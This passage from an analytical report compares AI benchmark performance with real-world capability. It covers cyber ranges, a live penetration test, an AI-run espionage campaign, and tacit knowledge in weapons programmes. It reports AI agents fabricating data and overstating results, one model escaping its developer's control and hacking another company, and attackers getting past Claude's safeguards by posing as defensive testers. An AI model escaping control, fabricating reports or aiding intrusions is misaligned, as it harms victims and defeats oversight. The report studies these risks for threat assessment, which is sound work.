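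### What makes the gap look too narrow

Staff choose which tasks to hand over, and they presumably favour those they expect an agent to manage. The tasks they keep for themselves don't appear in the data, whereas an agent has to attempt every task in a benchmark. This selection therefore makes agents look better at real work than they would on a random sample of it, which narrows the measured gap between benchmark and real-work performance.

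This effect could be as large as any of the others. Suppose researchers keep half of their tasks at each length for themselves, and agents would succeed only half as often on those as on the tasks researchers delegate. The success rates for all tasks would then be about 35% and 26% instead of 46% and 35%, and the 80% horizon would fall to about five minutes. Researchers also keep tasks for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as enjoying them or finding them quicker to do than to explain, so the true effect may be much smaller.

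If OpenAI still excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes in November, that probably narrows the gap too. It is easy to tell whether an agent has repaired a broken script, but harder to tell whether its analysis of an experiment was sound. The excluded tasks are therefore likely to be messier than the rest, and agents may fail more of them.

The table shows how far the ratio for OpenAI moves when a single assumption changes.

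| Assumption | Benchmark horizon at 80% | OpenAI horizon at 80% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam's matched comparison | 8.8 h | 16 min | 33 |
| METR's measurements replace the ECI estimate | 5 to 8 h | 16 min | 20 to 30 |
| One in ten delegated tasks is impossible | 8.8 h | 26 min | 20 |
| Success falls with length as steeply as on METR's tasks | 8.8 h | 30 min | 18 |
| OpenAI's estimates are in insiders' minutes | 8.8 h | 96 min | 5 to 6 |
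| Staff keep half of tasks, and agents do half as well on those | 8.8 h | 5 min | 110 |

Agents do worse on real work than benchmarks predict in every row, but the ratio varies by a factor of 20, so an analyst can't treat 33 as a measured penalty for messiness and multiply a threat model's hours by it. Part of the ratio reflects the difference between insiders' and newcomers' hours, which an analyst should correct by changing the units. It also depends partly on the choice of 80% success. At 50%, METR's figure of 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's implied horizon, and a working week is about 18 times that horizon.

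Epoch AI has tested models on real work without relying on what staff choose to delegate in daily use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This supports Naam's view that a high ECI score doesn't guarantee good work on ordinary jobs. But a model can fall short of that standard and still do most of a job well, so this result doesn't show whether the gap is fivefold or thirtyfold.

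### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June.

Here too, the answer depends on the success rate. In the seven months from March to October, OpenAI's implied 80% horizon grew by only about 30%, from 13 minutes to 16. But its 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. Faisal gives METR's doubling time as 3.6 months, which would mean 3.8-fold growth over the same period. The gap therefore tripled at 80% success but widened by only about half at 50%, where OpenAI's data are much stronger.

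Changes in what people delegate make even the 50% trend uncertain. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were giving agents longer and more high-level work as the year went on. If tasks of each length also became harder, the success rates understate how much agents improved. But The Rundown AI points out that researchers may also have become better at choosing tasks that suit agents, so some of the rise in success may be due to their experience rather than better models. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving its latest agents the tasks that researchers delegated in March.

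## Cyberattack simulations, live networks and real intrusions

Company records show how agents cope with harmless real work. Evaluators can test hacking more realistically than other harmful operations, because they can build a copy of a company's network or get an owner's permission to attack a real one. Spies and criminals also use AI agents to break into networks, and investigators have published some of their findings.

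The table puts these settings in rough order of realism and shows which messy features each one has.

| Setting | Active defenders | Irrelevant systems | Unknown route | Costly mistakes | Need to stay unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single puzzle | No | Almost none | No, a solution certainly exists | No | No |
| Simulated network with a planted route | No | A few | No, a solution certainly exists | No | No |
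| Hardened simulated network, no planted route | Security software only | A few | Yes | Hardly | Only from software |
| Live network, tested with permission | Staff watch but let the tester continue | Thousands | Yes | Safety rules limit them | No |
| Real intrusion | Often | Often thousands | Yes | Yes | Usually |

The table's order is approximate, because a well-built simulation can have stronger defences than a neglected real network. Each step down also changes several features at once, so it's unclear which of them caused a lower success rate.

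### Puzzles and the first simulated network

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the solver breaks into a small target system to retrieve hidden text, called the flag. The solver knows that a way in exists, and finding the flag immediately confirms success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has used such puzzles for years. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level puzzles. No model could solve puzzles at that level before April 2025.

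Puzzles test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks and defences. The weaknesses in its early ranges form a chain that starts when the attacker first gets access to the network. One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

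Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, which it did in three of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

Opus 4.6 did worse than its time horizon predicts. With a 12-hour horizon, it should have about a 39% chance of completing a 20-hour task (β = 0.86, as before), and at that rate 10 failures in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. That fits the idea that messier work is harder for agents than its length implies, but it is only one task. Agents also fail every time on some tasks near their horizon, and The Last Ones may have been one of those for Opus 4.6. The 20-hour length is an estimate, and AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, a point at which Mythos Preview was still improving with a larger budget.

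The Decoder reports that a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, a gain that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. A small improvement in reliability on each step could also explain it. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need about 96% success on each step to finish three times in 10, and about 98% to finish six times in 10.

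The newer version also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in three of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Cooling Tower centres on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. The earlier version had got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial ones.

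Neither range had defenders or defensive software, and agents were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that it was unclear whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to compromise.

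Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes Zero Energy, a range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate domains for the company's general systems, their management and the research itself. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and security software on the machines. The agents started on a computer with access to the network but no login. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no other guidance.

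Without a planted route, there is no guarantee that a solution exists, as there always was in puzzles and earlier ranges. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or there was no route to find.

AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
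| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. With 12 successes out of 12, the true success rate could be as low as about 78%, which would still be very high for a network whose builders had tried to leave no way in. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

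Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Building a network takes far longer than attacking one, so it is meaningless to compare that time, as some did, with the five months AISI spent on the range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a better measure of how surprising the result was, quoting AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as having expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

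AISI also saw new behavior from the two Astra models in its ranges. They formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The LessWrong author suspected that slightly older models were weak at tasks needing a new approach. Zero Energy is therefore evidence that by late 2026 the strongest models had at least partly overcome this weakness in hacking.

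An outside evaluation had found a much smaller gap between the two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all of its network attack simulations and GPT-5.6 Sol on 94% of them. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra solved every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. Irregular's networks were easy enough that both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them. A high score on simulated networks therefore means little without a description of the networks.

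#### How far Zero Energy resembles a defended company

Zero Energy ran security software on its machines, but had no security team or automated system to investigate and respond to alerts. Thesis9 points out that the test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network.

AISI also misconfigured a router in the range, which let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The agents still had no login, but AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. An intruder attacking from the internet would first have to gain that foothold, and the result doesn't show how often the models could do so. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

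The range was also easier to attack than a well-run company's network. An important set of Windows protections was off because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards. The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Those safeguards affect who could carry out such an attack, but not what the models can do.

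The task was harder in some ways because the agents worked without human help and could not go online to look things up or download tools. AISI thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could each improve the results, which it describes as a floor on what the models can do.

Zero Energy has no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old machines that accumulate in most organisations. These differences could make it easier or harder to attack than a real company's network, where an intruder has more to search through but also many more chances to find something left unprotected. AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so Zero Energy is difficult to place on a scale of human hours.

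### Agents against professionals on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a large research university's live computer science networks, with the university's permission. The networks contained about 8,000 machines, including Unix servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. Lin and colleagues also recruited 10 professional penetration testers, whom organisations pay to look for weaknesses by attacking with permission. They paid each tester $2,000 and asked for at least 10 hours of work. The agents got the same student-level account and the same kind of computer as the testers.

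Three existing agent systems found nothing. Two refused the task, and the third stalled while surveying the network. The results below are for the other existing systems and two versions of ARTEMIS, a new system that Lin and colleagues built. The score adds points for the severity of each weakness and the technical skill needed to find and exploit it.

| Participant | Rank of 15 | Score | Reports submitted | Reports that were valid |
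|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 111.4 | 13 | 13 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 2 | 95.2 | 11 | 9 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 53.2 | 11 | 6 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 38.6 | 7 | 4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 23.6 | 7 | 4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 19.4 | 5 | 4 |

Cheap agents did not beat the professionals, although the study's headline numbers can give that impression. The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, almost exactly the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The version that cost $18 an hour came seventh, ahead of five of the 10 people. Costs have since fallen considerably. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour, and the whole run cost less than three hours of a professional's time. The two tests are too different to compare the quality of the work.

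#### The same model on puzzles and on the network

GPT-5's three results in the table differ widely. Lin and colleagues also ran the model on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, where it solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference they put down to chance. On the university's network, GPT-5 scored nearly three times as high with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent, a gap that did not appear on Cybench.

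Much of that difference seems to come from persistence. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent in just under two hours. ARTEMIS kept a task list, summarised its progress, cleared its memory and resumed. It also ran several sub-agents at once to follow different leads. Some of the gap between clean and messy work therefore depends on the software around the model, which attackers can improve without waiting for a better model.

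ARTEMIS was persistent, but it didn't recognise everything worth pursuing. Lin and colleagues took four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version hints at five levels of detail, with up to two hours for each attempt. It found the weakness in at least seven of the 12 attempts with more specific hints, and in at most one of the eight with the vaguest hints. It found each weakness at least once, so it could do the technical work when it knew what to look for. Puzzles include that information, because their authors have already chosen the target.

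The network's untidiness sometimes hindered people more than ARTEMIS. None of the 10 professionals got into an old server that their web browsers would not load, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line. But ARTEMIS handled graphical interfaces badly, and eight of the professionals found a serious weakness that required one.

#### False findings

Professionals submitted 71 reports, of which two were invalid. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which seven were invalid. In one of the invalid reports, ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the server had only returned it to the login page. ARTEMIS had relied on a status code that normally means success, but a person looking at the screen would have seen the mistake at once.

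The scoring formula doesn't deduct points for false reports, so ARTEMIS's ranking doesn't reflect them. A university's staff can discard a false report in a few minutes, but an intruder who bases the next step of an operation on a login that doesn't exist may waste a day or alert somebody.

The study was also much more lenient than a real intrusion, because the IT department knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that it would normally have blocked. Participants had 10 hours, whereas most professional tests take one to two weeks, which gives a careful tester more time to follow up difficult leads. The study ran each version of ARTEMIS only once at full length, so a second run could have changed its rank by several places. The top professional had studied the network from outside before the official start, which may have widened the lead over ARTEMIS.

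### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

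This setting has all of the messy features in the table at the start of this section. Anthropic estimates that Claude nevertheless did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself, and that people contributed the remaining 10 to 20% of the effort. The people chose the targets, and then stepped in at points where a decision would be hard to reverse:

- They approved the move from surveying a target to attacking it.
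- They authorised the use of stolen login details to go deeper into a network.
- They decided which data to take and keep.

In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a way in, and a person spent two to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes deciding what to steal.

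The operators may have kept these decisions because Claude could not be trusted with them, or because they wanted control of an operation that could embarrass their government. Anthropic's account gives some support to the first explanation. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have login details that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check every result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ARTEMIS also reported false successes on the university's network, so the problem was more likely a general weakness of 2025 agents than a quirk of this campaign.

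The attackers also made the work less messy for Claude. They told it that it was helping a security firm with defensive testing. Their framework divided each attack into small technical jobs for separate copies of Claude, recorded progress and moved the attack from one phase to the next. Each copy's job was therefore closer to a clean task than to an intrusion. Threat models divide operations into steps in much the same way, and this case suggests that capable attackers can do so in practice. But the share of the work that Claude did does not measure how well it would have done without the framework.

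The campaign was also conspicuous. Claude made thousands of requests at a rate of several per second, which no human team could match, and the sustained activity led Anthropic to detect it. An attacker running a model on private computers would not have faced that kind of detection. Anthropic doesn't explain why most of the 30 targets escaped, so it is unclear whether defenders stopped the agents or the agents failed on their own.

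Anthropic is the only direct source for the figure of 80 to 90%, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted that outside security experts were sceptical of its account. The figure measures the quantity of work rather than its difficulty, so scanning hundreds of services adds far more to the total than choosing the one that matters.

### What happened in 2026

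In July 2026, an AI system trained to probe for digital vulnerabilities escaped OpenAI's control and hacked another company on its own, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). OpenAI later identified the company as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

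These incidents weaken the idea that an agent needs a person to approve each critical step, a possibility the 2025 campaign had left open. They are poor evidence about success rates, because nobody has counted the real systems that models tried and failed to enter. They also show that real networks can be easier to enter than Zero Energy. The Astra models needed original research to get through a network that experts had secured, while the models in the summer's incidents mostly found exposed passwords.

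Deliberate attacks rose more slowly. Martin wrote on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks to match the record rate at which software makers had been issuing security fixes. By 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using agent software originally meant for authorised testing. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker wouldn't already have. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

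The attackers in these cases typically used cheap open models or got access to commercial ones through illegal resellers. AISI found in 2025 that open models were six to 10 months behind the strongest models in hacking, and it measured a smaller gap in 2026. The autumn's attacks therefore probably show what somewhat older models can do in real conditions, but they don't show what the same people could do with a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra.

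### Defenders, silence and the choice of target

In April AISI announced that its future ranges would include endpoint detection (software that watches each machine for suspicious activity), active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has security software on its machines but lacks the other two. Progress on the remaining features is also uneven. By December the strongest models could find an unknown route through a hardened network without hints, which ARTEMIS had been bad at a year earlier, but that network was small and orderly. Repeating the university study with an Astra model would test whether they can also do it among 8,000 machines.

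Live defenders would change the work in ways that a harder static network doesn't. An agent that fails an attempt on Zero Energy loses only time and can try something else. If a security team is watching, it may respond to the same attempt by closing the route or removing the intruder. Speed would matter too. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took more than 15 hours, long enough for someone to see an evening alert the next morning. Opponents, changing surroundings and irreversible mistakes are three of METR's messiness factors, and the ranges have barely tested them.

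Irregular has separately measured evasion, the ability to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52% of its evasion challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on 51%. On finding and exploiting weaknesses, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 85%. Evasion hardly improved between the two models, although they were far apart on Zero Energy. If an operation had to evade detection at three independent points with a 52% chance at each, it would stay unnoticed only about 14% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real detection points are not independent and a model that fails an isolated challenge might choose a quieter method in a real network. Still, evasion is the best-measured messy feature on which models lag behind their other skills.

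Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not attack fully hardened targets. This seems to contradict AISI, which concluded that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. But "hardened" has no standard meaning, and Zero Energy lacked some protections and included a starting point inside the network, so both evaluators could be right about the targets they used.

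How much the untested features matter depends on whether the attacker needs a particular victim. A criminal group that wants money can attack many companies and profit from the ones nobody is monitoring, and the NCSC's reports suggest that agents already help with this. For that kind of threat, most of the gap between simulations and reality has closed, and simulations may make the work look harder than it is. But an attacker who wants to sabotage one well-defended power company has to get past its security team, and no public test has yet measured how often an agent can do that.

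## Laboratory trials and weapons-programme histories on tacit knowledge

A network intrusion happens entirely on computers, so an agent could in principle do every step. Growing cells or shaping metal also takes manual skill and a trained eye. Tacit knowledge, or skill that is hard to write down, could make this work take much longer than the written instructions suggest. Scholars of weapons programmes have argued for decades that it does, while some biosecurity researchers now think this barrier is overrated. A few experiments with novices in real laboratories provide evidence on this question.

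### Copying a bomb with the plans in hand

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues, with qualifications, that the world could forget how to make nuclear weapons. If designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the work, even if it had all the documents. The article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on interviews with nearly 50 current and retired staff of weapons laboratories and on the histories of national programmes.

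Nuclear weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer with the right physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried and failed to write a classified textbook on the subject. The designers had a motive to stress experience, because they gained it through nuclear tests and many of them opposed a test ban. But MacKenzie and Spinardi note that the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge.

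The weapons-programme histories are harder to explain away. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, and some from an unwelcome discovery about the metal, a fact that could be written down but that nobody had known. Much of the rest was practical engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple. The physicists were among the best-informed people in the world on the subject, and they still badly underestimated the work.

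Britain's programme is the most instructive because its team had notes and had also helped build the original bomb. More than 20 British scientists worked at Los Alamos, several in central roles. After an American law ended the collaboration in 1946, they wrote a working manual from memory, hoping to copy the American bomb without repeating the laboratory's work. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had also passed the plans to the Soviet Union, remembered the design especially well.

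The British team could list the bomb's components and explain its principle clearly, but they didn't know how to make the parts. Nobody from the British mission had worked on everything, and their knowledge of plutonium metalworking was sketchy. Some cast components shrank unevenly, and no one found a way to stop it. Production workers had to practise newly invented techniques for the electrical circuits until they could do them reliably. The project's leader changed the design in 1950 because of a concern about safety in flight, and the team changed it again in 1951, so the bomb was no longer a copy of the original.

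Britain took five years, from 1947 to 1952, to make an atomic bomb, which the United States had done in three. In 1944 officials had expected all atomic research, including reactors, to need under 400 staff, but by the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people besides its industrial workers, over 1,000 of them on weapons.

Missing tacit knowledge accounts for some of the two extra years, as the list of problems shows, but not all of them. Other parts of the British state resisted releasing skilled staff, and the country had less to spend on producing nuclear material. The team also had to repeat experiments because the numerical results had stayed in America, which was a loss of written rather than tacit knowledge.

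Other countries' records look similar:

| Country | What it had from earlier programmes | Start | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | Detailed diagram and description, from Fuchs | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | Manual written from memory, and staff from Los Alamos | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | No design that is publicly known | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
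| China | Soviet training and equipment, but little on design | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 |

Scientists in every later nuclear weapons programme knew that a bomb could be built, but no programme was faster than the first. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, recalled that his scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments despite having stolen plans. According to American officials, Pakistan received the detailed design of a weapon that China had already tested, and still needed several years to master part of it.

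All of these countries also had to produce their own nuclear material, so the dates reflect industrial work as well as weapon design. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that this, along with differences in urgency and resources, rules out any conclusion of the form "it takes x years to design a nuclear weapon". The closest to a clean comparison is Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in September 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents and the national stock of nuclear material. Its first two devices failed, a third disappointed, and it had no success until March 1955. But part of the delay came from Livermore's choice to try new designs instead of copying old ones.

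Some of the history counts against a strong version of the argument about tacit knowledge. Every country's first test seems to have worked, so lack of contact with earlier designers slowed programmes but did not make them fail. Three of the four countries known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the move faster than the Americans had. Tacit knowledge seems to matter most at the beginning, as it did for the contractors who spent over an hour learning their way around METR's repository before a five-minute repair. Every well-documented programme also aimed for a sophisticated arsenal, and MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that a group content with a crude weapon would avoid much of the work.

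### Why biological programmes disappointed their sponsors

The same argument about biology comes mainly from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) found from studies of past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, that acquiring the information and expertise for a weapon did not guarantee success. A later book with the same main title adds interviews with former weapons scientists from both countries, and concludes that development was difficult, slow and expensive, and rarely gave sponsors what they expected, however much they spent.

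*Barriers to Bioweapons* gives two reasons why these weapons are hard to develop. The first is that living organisms respond to their surroundings and to how people handle them, so they behave unpredictably, and specialised knowledge matters more than it would with a stable substance. The second is that a programme depends on how well it creates knowledge and passes it on. The book's abstract says covert programmes have particular trouble with this, because the precautions that prevent detection get in the way of producing knowledge. A case study of a former Soviet production site in Kazakhstan, published through NCEEER, a council for research on Eurasia and Eastern Europe, similarly concluded that money, recipes and equipment were not enough, because the necessary skills came from the accumulated experience of the people who had worked there.

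A timed benchmark task can't include the delays that secrecy causes. A baseliner works alone on a problem that doesn't have to be kept secret. In a covert programme, a technician who gets stuck may not know which colleague has seen the problem before, or may not be allowed to ask. Time estimates in a threat model are therefore too low for such a programme if they are based on competent people working in the open.

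It is unclear how far this applies to a small group. The Soviet and American programmes were meant to produce weapons that an army could use, and bureaucracy could hinder their work. A few people working together have no departments to coordinate, but they have far fewer skills among them. They might also ask an AI model some questions that they could not safely ask a colleague. However, according to a summary of an interview with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley by George Mason University (2024), she holds that AI doesn't remove the barrier, since new tools require new expertise to solve the problems they create. Researchers have since been able to test this prediction about how people use models.

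### The case that the barrier is overrated

People who think analysts give too much weight to tacit knowledge mainly argue that people can put much of it into words or pictures, and that the rest is easier to acquire than commonly believed.

Revill and Jefferson made an early form of the first argument, writing that information and communications technology had partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. A video can show a hand movement that a written method can't describe, and a forum can record tricks that one laboratory used to keep to itself.

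In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments of AI models give false comfort because they assume that weapons development depends on tacit knowledge. Their main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. From cases like this they list elements that make a technical project succeed, all of which a language model can describe in words. They then talked with three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus.

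The example shows that someone can do difficult chemistry without an apprenticeship. It is much weaker evidence of how often people succeed, because a success attracts attention while an unknown number of failures go unnoticed. It also comes from chemistry, where the materials are more predictable than the living organisms in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account. The conversations show what the models could explain, but no novice in the study took the explanations into a laboratory, so the study does not show whether explanations alone are enough.

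The second argument comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, write with colleagues who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. They complain that people use one phrase for skills that take very different amounts of time to learn, and they offer estimates for each:

| Skill | Time a novice needs to learn it |
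|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to other equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills in the lower rows are real barriers for a novice, but argue that the simplest kinds of misuse would need only those in the upper rows. As evidence that people can acquire these, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition in engineering biological systems. Nearly all of these people had teachers, however, and in the first row supervision cuts the time from weeks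 to days. The numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory skills, but not how fast they would learn them alone.

The estimates also affect how an analyst should count hours. A procedure that takes a trained technician an afternoon takes a novice an afternoon plus weeks of learning. As with the contractors in METR's repository, the analyst should count the learning time once for the whole operation, and not at all for someone already trained.

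### Troubleshooting on paper

Most evidence about AI in this area comes from written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025, consists of difficult practical questions about laboratory methods and why an experiment went wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions require images, so the report tested a newer model on the other 107. Human experts had scored 21.1% on those 107.

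Models soon overtook experts on a virology troubleshooting test. In a post on lessons from a laboratory trial, METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. This result made the test famous and was the main reason to think that a model might stand in for an experienced colleague.

The experts got only about a fifth of the questions right, though, so a model could do better than 94% of them and still be wrong about half the time. That is an impressive score on a written test, but a novice in a laboratory who can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones may spend a week following a wrong one.

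Novices gain a lot from language models when the whole task stays on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices using several leading models with novices using only the internet, on eight sets of biology questions and computer-based tasks. The group with models did better on seven of the eight sets, and beat expert scores on three of the four sets that had them. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that the group with models was 4.16 times as accurate overall as the internet-only group. The novice study had 57 participants, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such trials.

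The novices frequently did worse than the models working alone. Some of the information available from the models was lost before any laboratory work began, because the novices had to ask for it, recognise it and decide whether to trust it.

### 153 novices at the bench

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of AI help in a physical laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Both groups worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

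The five tasks represented parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants had to measure small volumes accurately, keep cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce the virus and measure a quantity of RNA. They had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models, but no training in laboratory techniques. The task descriptions gave only the goal, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, and the people who assessed their samples didn't know which group had made them.

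The main outcome was completing the three middle tasks. The intervals for cell culture in the table below follow from the published counts.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks completed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture completed | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.60) |
| Cell culture, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.60) |
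| Typical task, estimated from all five together | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The interval is wide because only nine people in the trial succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But even at the top of the interval, a ratio of 2.62, only about 17% of the novices with AI would have finished.

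The smaller outcomes mostly favour the AI group. Its members succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average and with fewer attempts. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had got further at 21 of them. They made their pooled estimate after the fact and treat it as suggesting a modest benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that the design deliberately made conditions very hard for novices, and takes the main result as some reassurance that there was no large effect.

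#### How long the work would have taken

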